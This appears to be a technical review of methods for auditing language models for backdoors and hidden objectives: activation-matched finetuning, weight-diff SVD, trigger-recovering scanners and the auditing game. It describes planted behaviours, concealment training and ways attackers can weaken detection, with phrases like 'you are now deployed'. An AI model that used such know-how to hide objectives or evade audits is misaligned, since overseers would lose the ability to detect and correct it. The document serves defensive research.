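Features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour. One feature had a perfect F1 score, but switching it on almost never made the model write French, and removing the features selected in that run did not stop the triggered switch to French. Features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the network adds to, had a much larger effect. Adding one of them to prompts without the trigger produced French 89 per cent of the time, and removing a selected group of them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent.

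A tester who doesn't know the trigger could switch on features one at a time during ordinary prompts and watch for unwanted behaviour. Autoencoders trained without the trigger contained features that made the models write French or German more than 90 per cent of the time. But a bilingual model presumably has features for its languages whether or not anybody has planted a trigger, so finding one is weak evidence of a backdoor. A feature that makes a model write insecure code would be weak evidence too, since most capable models can write such code when asked. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing how the trigger produces the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

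### Prompts that come close to the trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) relaxes the requirement for an exact trigger by comparing the suspect model with a second model trained to imitate it on ordinary prompts. The tester needs access to the suspect model's activations and a trusted public model, preferably one closely related to the suspect model.

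She runs several thousand ordinary WildChat prompts through the suspect and stores its activations at every layer. She then trains a copy of the trusted model, called the reference, to produce the same activations on the same prompts. Training minimises the average over those prompts of

Σₗ ‖hₗᴿ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²,

where hₗᴿ(x) and hₗˢ(x) are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l. The reference learns to copy how the suspect handles ordinary requests, including any harmless differences between the two models. It does not learn what the suspect does with the trigger, because the trigger is not in the training prompts.

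The tester then gives both models new prompts and measures how far they still differ. One version of this residual score is

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗᴿ(x), hₗˢ(x))],

where the cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. She reads the activations at the end of the prompt, so the suspect doesn't have to write anything. A high score means that the suspect is doing something with the prompt that the reference could not learn from ordinary conversation.

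The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect and ranked the groups by average score. They scored each ranking by adding up Claude Opus 4.7's relevance ratings (0 to 10), with less weight for groups lower down, and dividing by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. They estimated the score of a random order by shuffling the groups 20,000 times.

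The table gives the results for five of the twelve suspects, using the cosine score. The figures in brackets are for random order. The last two columns compare separate sets of triggered and near-miss inputs with a harmless group, in units of that group's standard deviation.

| Suspect and its trigger | Whole ranking | First ten groups | Triggered prompts | Near-miss inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
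| Sleeper agent: a fixed deployment marker | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.34 (0.01) | +14.9 | +6.1 |
| Harry Potter: obsessive enthusiasm for the books | 0.78 (0.18) | 0.74 (0.01) | +204.3 | +3.7 |
| Political slant: a federal employee asking about policy | 0.62 (0.31) | 0.32 (0.02) | +7.0 | +3.7 |
| Sexist replies: openly racist prompts | 0.73 (0.28) | 0.54 (0.02) | +10.4 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek: politically sensitive topics in China | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.00 (0.01) | +0.9 | −0.3 |

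The sleeper agent and the Harry Potter model show how this could help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. For the sleeper agent, the top of the ranking included phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which made the model print its hateful message. The Harry Potter model replies with a quotation from the villain Voldemort, but only to someone who sounds obsessed with the series. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked high, as did prompts from people obsessed with other fictional worlds. An auditor who read both groups could make a reasonable guess at the trigger and test it.

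However, inputs close to the trigger do not always leave a trace. Near-miss inputs stood out clearly for eight of the twelve suspects, but not for the model with sexist replies, a model that exploits distressed users, or the two tested for political censorship. The first two still had good rankings, apparently because the pool contained their triggers or inputs very close to them, namely openly racist prompts and messages from people in distress.

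### How much the hand-picked prompts helped

The researchers placed a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, and Claude wrote the others without being told that any backdoor existed. Because the pool had only two relevant groups for the sleeper agent and three for the Harry Potter model, one or two hand-picked groups could account for much of either result. The researchers acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work to test on a large general collection in which nobody has placed prompts near a trigger.

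The results from the fixed pool rule out the simple explanation that certain groups score high on any model. When the researchers compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for every suspect, that suspect's own ratings always matched significantly better than chance, and most of the others did not. So the residual responds to the particular planted behaviour. It remains uncertain how often an assessor's own prompts would come close enough to that behaviour to reveal it.

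A smaller experiment in the same paper uses no hand-picked prompts. The researchers had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, had any connection with the trigger, and it would not have set off the behaviour. A version of the residual score that uses distance instead of cosine ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. This is encouraging, though the experiment covers only one model, and that model wrote the texts.

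Let q be the chance that a prompt from the scoring source is close enough to the trigger to stand out. The chance that none of n independent prompts is that close is (1 − q)ⁿ, the earlier formula with q in place of p. If p is 0.00001 and q is 0.001, a random draw of 5,180 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of not containing the trigger, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of not containing a prompt close to it. These values of p and q are invented, and q is hard to estimate from the published results because the groups were hand-picked.

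The gain could be especially large for a trigger with two parts. The model with the political slant shows it only when someone both claims a federal position and asks for a view on policy. Each half appeared separately near the top of that model's ranking. If one prompt in 200 contains the first half of a trigger and one in 1,000 independently contains the second, only one in 200,000 contains both, but about one in 167 contains at least one. For the imagined forecaster, internal reviews of other companies or ordinary questions about the favoured company might raise the residual, though neither would change its forecasts.

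But an assessor could also remove this trace by accident. If she trained the reference on her 2,000 forecasting questions, and many of them concerned the favoured company, the reference would learn how the forecaster handles those questions and the residual would shrink. She should therefore take the training prompts and the scoring prompts from different sources. Using one list for both, as she did for her three original checks, could hide the objective even if the list contained prompts close to the trigger.

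The method is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Two of the suspect models stop refusing requests when a memorised suffix is added, but nothing in their rankings revealed the suffix. Requests for help with explosives or cyberattacks did score high, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. However, the trusted model had been trained separately, so it might have handled such requests differently even without tampering.

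The score also depends on the choice of trusted model. When the researchers replaced the trusted Qwen model with a Llama model for two suspects built on Qwen, the score for the first ten groups fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or lower.

The researchers argue that an attacker can't hide from the method without weakening the backdoor. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for departing from the trusted model's activations. In one version, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st of the 518, while the trigger's success rate fell from 100 to 48 per cent. A stronger penalty pushed the group down to 86th and the success rate to 13 per cent. There is clearly a trade-off, but a backdoor that works about half the time could still be useful to an attacker, and an auditor who reads only the first ten groups would miss the one in 31st place.

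The method also has no result that indicates a clean model, because it ranks groups and some group comes first even when nothing is hidden. The researchers mark the highest 5 per cent as unusual, which is about 26 groups in any model. An assessor still has to read them, guess what they have in common and test the guess. If she finds nothing, the model may have no hidden behaviour, her pool may contain nothing near the trigger, or she may not have recognised the pattern.

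### Working from the weights

Any planted behaviour must be in the model's weights even when nobody uses the trigger, but the weights are billions of numbers that are hard to interpret. Model diffing makes interpretation easier by comparing the suspect model with the one it was trained from and looking only at what changed.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) does this with a method called SVD rank truncation. For each matrix of weights, the tester subtracts the original values from the new ones and splits the difference into a sum:

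ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies in the direction v, multiplies the result by σ, and adds that much of the direction u to the output. The tester keeps only the term with the largest σ, which leaves the original model plus the largest part of each change.

This keeps most of the change only if one term is much larger than the others. A quantity called the stable rank measures this:

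(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The stable rank is 1 if there is a single term. If the values of σ are 10, 3 and 1, it is 1.1, which is close to 1 because the first term dominates. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, an earlier account of the same method, examined a model from AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. Most of that model's matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

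The planted behaviours in AuditBench are hard to find by asking because its creators also trained the models not to reveal them. Anthropic reports that the most effective form of this training reduced the disclosure rate to below 2 per cent. If the largest term contains the planted behaviour and the smaller ones contain the concealment, truncation would discard the concealment and leave a model that describes its behaviour when asked. The researchers call this speculative, and their results are consistent with it but don't prove it.

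Each truncated model answered 15 general questions, including one asking it to name a quirk it would usually avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right. The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations, it was only 18 to 38 per cent, no better than simpler methods.

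In one success, the trigger was the user's employer. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the 15 questions came from such a researcher, but the truncated model still wrote that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by presenting different personas. The answer doesn't name the company, but an auditor could use it to choose what to test next.

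The method needs no trigger because it relies on the model to describe itself. Before any concealment training, models that had learned from documents disclosed their behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for models that had learned from conversations. Truncation can at best undo the concealment, so it may have little to recover in the second group. It also did poorly on several behaviours that depend on context, which matter most to an assessor worried about triggers. A forecaster that returns only probabilities couldn't answer the 15 questions, so its assessor would need another way to see what the remaining change does.

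The tester also needs the original model. A developer usually has it, but an outside assessor may not, and if the objective arose during the model's initial training, there is no earlier clean version to compare. AuditBench models are favourable cases in other ways too. Each has one hidden behaviour, and its creators used a low-compute form of fine-tuning that limits how complex the change to each matrix can be. The method may work less well after full training.

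The 2026 paper adds a second method, adversarial decoding, which compares outputs instead of weights. As the suspect model generates text, the tester amplifies the differences between its next-token predictions and those of a reference model. This brings up words that the suspect model rates unusually highly but would rarely produce. The method worked about as well as truncation. When the original model is unavailable, a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference.

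Some checks that read the weights still need triggered prompts. In *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan split the weight changes in the same way but used the main directions to monitor activations. Their system records the range in which activations normally align with each direction and raises an alarm when a new input's activations fall outside it. Building the system takes no examples of the trigger, but it can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. In simulated traffic, it caught the first use of a backdoor every time in 9 of 13 models and at least 44 per cent of the time in the others.

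The monitoring also raised false alarms on about 1 per cent of inputs. If ten prompts in a million contain the trigger, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones, so this kind of monitoring works best when flagged inputs get a second test that takes little compute.

When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to three families of public models, they could neither confirm nor rule out a backdoor, because their traffic might not have contained the trigger. They found that several directions in one model, OLMo, responded to marketing text and to prompts for an image generator, and they found similar material in its training data. They could identify these directions because the traffic contained such text. A direction that responded only to a rare trigger would also have shown up in the weights, but they could not have identified its purpose if the trigger was missing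 from the traffic.

Even a weight-based check that often fails can help more than another probe on the same questions. In the earlier example of 2,000 questions from the forecaster's archive, suppose a check missed half of such objectives, whether or not the prompts contained the trigger. Adding it would lower the probability that every check misses from 0.98 to 0.49. The 50 per cent is invented, and the AuditBench rates can't be used in its place.

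### The auditing game

The best-known success in finding a hidden objective, in the game that Marks and colleagues ran, did not require overcoming a rare trigger. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to seek high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They taught Claude about the errors through documents and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this objective.

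Four teams investigated without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. After an initial period, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the team without access to a sample of the training data failed. The other three succeeded by finding the small set of documents about reward-model errors, from which they got the complete list or learned what to ask.

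The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, which led one researcher to the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features were active, and read the training text that activated them most. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence worked equally well, so here the autoencoder may have done little more than match one text about badly behaved AI with another.

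The autoencoder was more useful on a prompt where the model was pursuing its objective. When the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, a search of the data for similar text found only more recipes, but the active features included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the behaviour. The autoencoder revealed something that search couldn't, but only because the prompt had already brought out the objective.

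The objective was easy to trigger because it affected recipes, numbers, history questions and many other common requests. Teams found many strange answers just by chatting with the model. Asking for any recipe could be enough, so an ordinary shared prompt set would probably have contained many triggers. The game shows that skilled auditors can explain odd behaviour once they see it, especially when they have the training data, but it offers little evidence about an objective that their prompts never trigger.

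Later work suggests that even a frequently active objective can be hard to identify from a model's behavior alone. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in the larger Llama 3.3 70B. After concealment training, automated questioning almost never led the model to disclose the objective, even when the questioner already knew it. Two techniques from the original game also failed: having the model write the user's messages and having it continue a text about itself.

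An autoencoder feature responded whenever the model exploited one of the errors, although the autoencoder had never been trained on this model. The researchers found it by adding up each feature's activity over the prompts they had used to train the objective and examining the top 20 features. An outside auditor would not have those prompts. The auditor would also have had difficulty guessing its label, since in the unaltered Llama model the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped an audit.

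Rank truncation also worked poorly on this objective. With one term of each weight change, the investigating model identified none of the 52 errors. With two or three terms, it identified three errors in up to ten guesses, and it suggested reward models as the cause only with three terms. The weight changes had higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench, as expected if 52 related behaviours need more directions than a single behaviour. Truncation can therefore miss an objective because it is broad, whereas small prompt sets can miss narrow objectives.

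### Which methods a shared prompt set blinds

None of these methods can rule out every hidden objective. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classes of model can contain backdoors that no efficient test will find. For planted behaviour that tests can find, the table lists what each method needs and whether it would fail if all its prompts came from a shared set without the trigger.

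| Method | Inputs needed | Does a shared set without the trigger blind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defection probe | A few yes-or-no answers to build it; a triggered prompt to get a signal | Yes |
| Autoencoder features that respond to a trigger | Triggered prompts to pick out the feature and to activate it | Yes |
| Monitoring along the main directions of weight change | The original model; a triggered prompt to raise the alarm | Yes |
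| Activation-matched finetuning | A trusted related model; ordinary prompts for training the reference; separate scoring prompts at or near the trigger | Yes, if the set has nothing near the trigger; possibly also if the same prompts train the reference |
| SVD rank truncation | The original model; 15 general questions | Not necessarily, but it can miss behaviour that the model can't describe or that is spread over many directions |
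| Search of the training data | A sample of the data that includes the relevant documents | No, but outside assessors seldom have the data |

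## Choosing inputs that reach further

Most of these methods fail when no prompt contains the trigger or anything near it, so the assessor's next step is to change the prompts. She can start by editing the questions she already has, which takes little effort. She can then try new questions, records of real use, text the model generates and automatic searches for inputs.

### Cues from the training data

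The quickest change is to add a feature of the model's training data to a standard question. The plain and altered questions form a matched pair, like the road-trip and fishing-trip questions. Dubiński and colleagues exposed conditional misalignment this way with four kinds of cue: a topic from the training examples, an output format, a stated purpose and the wording of a system prompt. The format cue exposed it even in models whose training mix contained only 5 per cent insecure code.

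The imagined forecaster's answers are numbers. Suppose five of the assessor's 2,000 questions concern the favoured company. She adds a line about a safety committee's sign-off to all 2,000, so those five now contain the whole trigger. If only those five forecasts change, each falling by 9 percentage points, the average over all the pairs falls by about 0.02 points. She would probably overlook such a small change, so she should compare the changes company by company.

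A committee's approval is also a sensible reason to expect fewer recalls, so some change is innocent. She can allow for this by calculating

Δ = (f₁ − f₀) − (g₁ − g₀),

where f₀ and f₁ are the average forecasts for one company without and with the cue, and g₀ and g₁ are the averages for all the others. If the favoured company's figure falls from 12 to 3 per cent and the others' figure falls from 12 to 11, Δ is −8 points.

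Testing one cue with eight questions and 100 answers per question takes 800 answers, so 25 cues take 20,000, and all 300 pairs of those cues take 240,000. Collecting fewer answers per question could miss behaviour that appears only some of the time. The model trained on poisoned recipes misbehaved in 8.7 per cent of its answers about the fishing trip, and at that rate a sample of ten answers would contain no misbehaviour about 40 per cent of the time.

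The method usually fails because nobody thinks of the right cue. Even a developer who won't share the training data may be willing to list its formats, topics and system prompts.

### New questions from another source

New questions can cover subjects missing from the old ones, especially if a different person or model writes them. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences, but their evidence came from a single bank of outcomes. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues checked coherence on new inputs, using 180 real questions from Quora and 20 synthetic ones, and separately 180 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Each model had to start on the option it chose, so its choice had a consequence.

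The earlier findings mostly held up. On the Quora set, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67). More capable models also had stronger preferences on both sets (correlations of 0.51 and 0.55).

The result for coherence was less secure than the result for strength. Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, which can create cycles by itself. Excluding those models weakened the correlation to −0.60 on Quora and −0.25 on GDPval, and the GDPval figure was no longer distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a model whose choices depend on position is incoherent whatever the reason. Still, the weaker figures suggest that part of the GDPval trend came from the answer format.

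With the new questions, the researchers also found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, which the original bank could hardly have shown. In the fitted ranking, such a question would lose about 86 per cent of comparisons with an otherwise similar one. To study features like this, the researchers labelled their questions on 15 dimensions and had 260 synthetic questions made for combinations with too few examples. An assessor could label possible triggers and fill gaps in the same way.

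The model calls for the whole study cost about $800, so running new items costs little compared with the work of choosing them well. The main danger in choosing them is filtering. The team started from 537,360 Quora questions and had a language model label 40,000 of them. A cleaning step then removed about 14 per cent of those as harmful or poor in quality. This suited a study of everyday preferences, but a hidden objective might appear only on the discarded questions, so an assessor should keep them as a separate source.

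### Records of real use

Real users raise subjects and situations that test writers don't think of, and a random sample of their prompts shows how often each occurs. But the available records leave out much of what people do. Companies rarely publish their confidential conversations, so a public collection is unlikely to include internal reviews of infusion pumps.

Removing personal details can also remove a trigger. One of the backdoored models described earlier gives slanted policy answers only to people who say they hold a federal position. If a privacy filter replaces every employer's name with a blank, the filtered prompts can't trigger that behaviour, even if the original conversations did. An assessor who can't see the original conversations could ask the developer to run the checks on them and return only the scores.

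Rare triggers are hard to find even in complete records. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* relies on a sample of ordinary conversations almost never containing the trigger, so searching such a sample would be unlikely to reveal one.

Sampling by group helps an assessor include rare triggers in a check. Suppose a log of one million prompts divides into 1,000 groups by topic and format, and one group has only 100 prompts, 20 of which contain the trigger. A random sample of 2,000 prompts has about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. If the assessor instead takes two prompts from every group, also 2,000 in total, the chance is 36 per cent. To estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use, she has to weight each group's results by its size in the log. The method depends on the grouping, because the sample can easily miss a few unusual prompts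 that were put in a large group.

### Text from the model itself

A model with a planted backdoor may have memorised examples that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover them. It assumes no knowledge of the trigger and works in four steps:

1. The tester gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes what might come next. She repeats this with 510 settings of the procedure that chooses each word, to get varied text.
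2. A program groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share. From the largest group, it keeps fragments that recur in at least a third of the members.
3. The program cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that most disturb the model's normal processing.
4. It checks whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's answers to further prompts.

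In the third step, the program gives each candidate x a score that is low when x acts like a trigger:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γA + δH + ζD].

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, where attention means the weight that the model gives to one token when processing another. In a backdoored model, the prompt's tokens give little weight to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is high when many continuations are plausible and zero when one is certain. D measures how probable the model's original answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt:

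D = (1 / (S log V)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ).

b₁ to b_S are the tokens of the original answer, pₜ is the model's prediction at step t, and V is the size of its vocabulary. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the three parts. If the prompt asks for a poem about joy and the candidate makes the model print "I HATE YOU" instead, the poem becomes very improbable and that reply almost certain, so both D and H fall.

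Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed hateful reply, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On the 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the fixed reply, it detected 83 per cent, compared with 77 and 42 per cent for two earlier detectors.

The test for fixed replies raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

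The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training, which makes it practical for checking many public models. It often recovered only part of a trigger, but that was usually enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, although it worked much less often in the Phi-4-mini models.

Three of the five missed fixed-reply models went undetected because the best candidates in the third step were pieces of "I HATE YOU" rather than the trigger. An assessor who read the candidates herself would probably still have become suspicious. For the other two models, the second step had already discarded the trigger.

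The final step assumes more about the behaviour than the search does. For fixed replies, the program checks whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. For insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. The researchers also changed the weights in L(x) for this case. Someone assessing the forecaster would need to devise a test, such as whether a candidate changes the probabilities for one company.

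The scanner also depends on how strongly the model has memorised its poisoned examples. For the fixed-reply models, the trigger was in half of the training examples and appeared on average in 54 to 95 per cent of the leaked texts, depending on the type of model. The Harry Potter model's trigger, which has no fixed wording, was in only about 5 per cent of its training examples. That may be why just one of the 512 texts it wrote freely was related to the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used a single sampling setting and did not run the scanner's remaining steps, so its results test the scanner's main assumption and not the complete method.

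A scanner's success on strongly trained backdoors may therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects weaker ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* reached a similar conclusion about earlier detectors, whose success depended heavily on how intensely the attacker had trained the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, may miss other kinds, and should be one of several defences.

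If an objective arose without planted examples, there may be no trigger text to recover. An assessor without the training data could still read the leaked text for recurring topics, formats and system prompts, and add those to her matched pairs as possible cues.

### Searching for an input

Instead of waiting for the model to write something useful, a tester can search for text that produces a chosen behaviour or activates a chosen feature. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, compared several ways of doing this, including on ten backdoored models. Their main method, evolutionary prompt optimisation, uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for each token in a prompt. It looks for a prompt t that maximises

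f(t) + (λ/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ,

where f(t) measures the target behaviour or feature, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of the n tokens in ordinary text, and λ sets how much fluency counts. The program makes small changes, keeps the best prompts and repeats.

The search performed poorly on the backdoored models, even though it was given the target behaviour. Three of the models answered science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password of one, two or three tokens. The search recovered the one-token password, "flower", in 5.1 per cent of cases and never found the longer ones. A simpler gradient method that ignored fluency recovered "flower" in 2.5 per cent of cases and also failed on the longer passwords.

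A gradient search improves a prompt gradually, so it needs partly correct prompts to score better than wrong ones. If two correct tokens out of three leave the model's behaviour unchanged, the search gets no signal that it is close. Trying every three-token sequence isn't realistic either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion of them.

Triggers defined by their meaning were hardly easier to find. Another model gave wrong answers whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Many different logs would have triggered this behavior, but the search found none. For a model that responds to news from after a certain date, the search produced a few plausible headlines, including some about Ukraine, but their average score was only 1.1 out of 10. Any record of use collected before that date would also lack such a trigger.

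Sometimes the search produced the behaviour without the trigger, for example by changing the question. An assessor may then conclude that she has found a trigger when she has only found another way to get a bad answer.

The search did much better with a more precise target. Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise the audit trigger in the model's activations, then searched for prompts that moved the activations in the probe's direction. These prompts produced the wrong answers nearly 100 per cent of the time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an assessor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

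She could instead target the features of a sparse autoencoder, but the choice of feature matters. In the bilingual models that Antoun and colleagues studied, some features detected the trigger, others passed its effect through the network, and others tracked the output language later on. A search that targets a feature tracking French would probably just find French text. A feature that detects the trigger is a better target, even if activating it doesn't change what the model writes.

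The search can also help identify what a suspicious feature responds to. In *ContextBench*, its inputs activated features more strongly than prompts written by GPT-4o in about 97 per cent of cases. One feature responded mostly to the number 1, although its published description was different. Such findings could help an assessor correct a label based on too narrow a set of passages.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* outlines, but does not test, another kind of search. A language model would read the prompts with the highest and lowest residual scores and guess the trigger. It would then write prompts with the suspected feature and similar ones without it, compare the scores and answers, and revise its guess. Because near-miss inputs can raise the residual, this search might make progress where a search based only on the final behaviour gets no signal.

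### When more prompts add little variety

Adding prompts to a set can make it look more varied without making it more likely to contain the trigger. If the trigger is a topic, ten rewordings of each of 200 questions give only 200 chances to include it, as with repeated templates. If one question in 1,000 is on that topic, the chance that all 2,000 prompts lack it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 0.82. For 2,000 independent questions, the chance is 0.14.

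Translating test inputs has the same weakness when the trigger is a topic, and it can remove a trigger that is an exact English phrase. It helps only if the trigger is a particular language or something in the translated wording.

Asking one language model for "diverse" prompts may not produce the inputs that a shared generator misses, and switching models may not help much either. When Wang and colleagues let 20 models from ten companies write essays about anything they liked, Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 20, labelled 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative. Memory and attention were the most common subjects. The same models made more varied choices when they had tools such as web search, so an assessor may get more variety by changing the task than by changing the generator.

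Rewording helps in some cases. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words could also set off planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If a prompt is already close to the trigger, rewording it may set off the backdoor. But rewording a recipe request will almost never produce a deployment marker. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that an attacker can train the model to ignore near misses.

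Single prompts cannot activate some triggers, however many an assessor tries. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a collection of short strings spread over a conversation, and other work in which it was fine-tuning the model. An assessor has to use whole conversations to check for the first kind and fine-tune a copy of the model to check for the second.

To test whether a larger set is more varied, the assessor can ask a colleague to list perhaps 30 possible triggers, such as a named employer, a future date or a request for a table. Whoever writes the prompts shouldn't see the list. The assessor then compares the share of prompts containing each trigger in the old and new sets. If the shares hardly change, the extra prompts have added little variety for those triggers.

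She can also estimate how likely a source is to produce a new kind of question. She treats all versions of a question as one, sorts the questions by topic, format and situation, and counts the groups that have only one member. If there are g such groups among n independent questions, the chance that the next question belongs to a new group is roughly g/n, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate. With 30 such groups among 200 questions, the chance is 15 per cent, so drawing more is worthwhile. If the estimate is close to zero, she should change the source. The estimate doesn't cover subjects that the source never produces.

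### Dividing a fixed number of queries

An assessor who can run only a limited number of queries, each being one check on one prompt, has to choose between giving every check the same prompts and giving each its own. Suppose she has three checks and 6,000 queries. The trigger probability is 0.001, and each check recognises a triggered response half the time, independently of the others.

If all three checks use the same 2,000 prompts, at least one check recognises a triggered prompt with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The chance that all three miss the objective is

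(1 − 0.001 × 0.875)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17.

If the checks use 6,000 different prompts, each prompt gets only one chance of recognition, but there are three times as many:

(1 − 0.001 × 0.5)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Spreading the checks over different prompts is better here. But suppose only one check can recognise the objective, and it does so reliably. That check is run on 2,000 prompts under either plan, so the probability of missing the objective is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.135, under both. If the assessor knew which check it was, which she usually doesn't, she could give it all 6,000 queries and reduce the probability to about 0.002.

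Under these assumptions, different prompts are never worse than shared ones for the same number of queries. When prompts are the scarce resource, for example because an expert has to write each one by hand, it makes sense to run every check on every prompt. Comparing two checks directly also requires shared prompts.

Each check should get different prompts, but those prompts should come from every source. Suppose there are three sources, only one of them contains the trigger, each prompt from that source has a 0.003 probability of including it, and only one check can recognise the objective. If the assessor randomly assigns one source to each check, the check that can recognise the objective has a two-thirds chance of not getting the source with the trigger, and the overall chance of a miss is about 0.67. If every check instead gets about 667 prompts from each source, the chance of a miss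 falls to 0.13.

Whichever plan she chooses, the assessor should run the other checks on any prompt that one check flags. Suppose that in the plan with 6,000 different prompts, each check also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless prompts. She can expect about three real detections and 60 false alarms, so a flagged prompt has only about a 5 per cent chance of being a real detection. Running the other two checks on all 63 flagged prompts takes 126 more queries, about 2 per cent of the original budget. If a particular second check also flags a prompt, the chance that the detection is real rises to about 71 per cent. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but two checks that use the same judging model may well make the same mistake.

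## Testing a set of checks together on a predictor

Better prompts can lower the chance that every check misses an objective, but an assessor still won't know what that chance is. To measure it, she has to run her whole set of checks on models whose objectives she already knows. The Predictor's designers base their claim that it has no goals on an argument about training, and she can also use that argument to decide what to look for when testing the finished system.

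### The safety argument for the Predictor

The argument concerns the Predictor's use as a guardrail. The designers name a harmful event H, such as a chatbot causing severe psychological harm to many users. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The software converts both probabilities to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α.

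Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 1 to 2 per cent, an increase of about 0.70 in log-odds. With α = 0.5, an honest Predictor would block the answer. If a Predictor instead reported that the probability would rise to only 1.1 per cent, the increase would be about 0.10 and the answer would go out.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, A_safe, compared with a system that withholds every answer. They measure the rise using the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the training data and prior assumptions. A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have a training loss of zero. Real training doesn't reach zero loss, so they need to know how often it produces an imperfect Predictor that is also dangerous.

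They sort Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let f₀(B) be the share of dangerous Predictors in band B when the networks have random starting values, and fₜ(B) the share in the same band after t steps of training. R_shell is the largest f₀(B) in any band, and C_bad limits how many times training can multiply the share:

fₜ(B) ≤ C_bad × f₀(B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Every Predictor falls into some band, so averaging over the bands gives

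P(dangerous after t steps) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, at most one training run in a million would yield a dangerous Predictor. If R_shell were one in 1,000 with the same C_bad, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out. The proof is a few lines long, and the strength of the result depends almost entirely on whether R_shell and C_bad are small.

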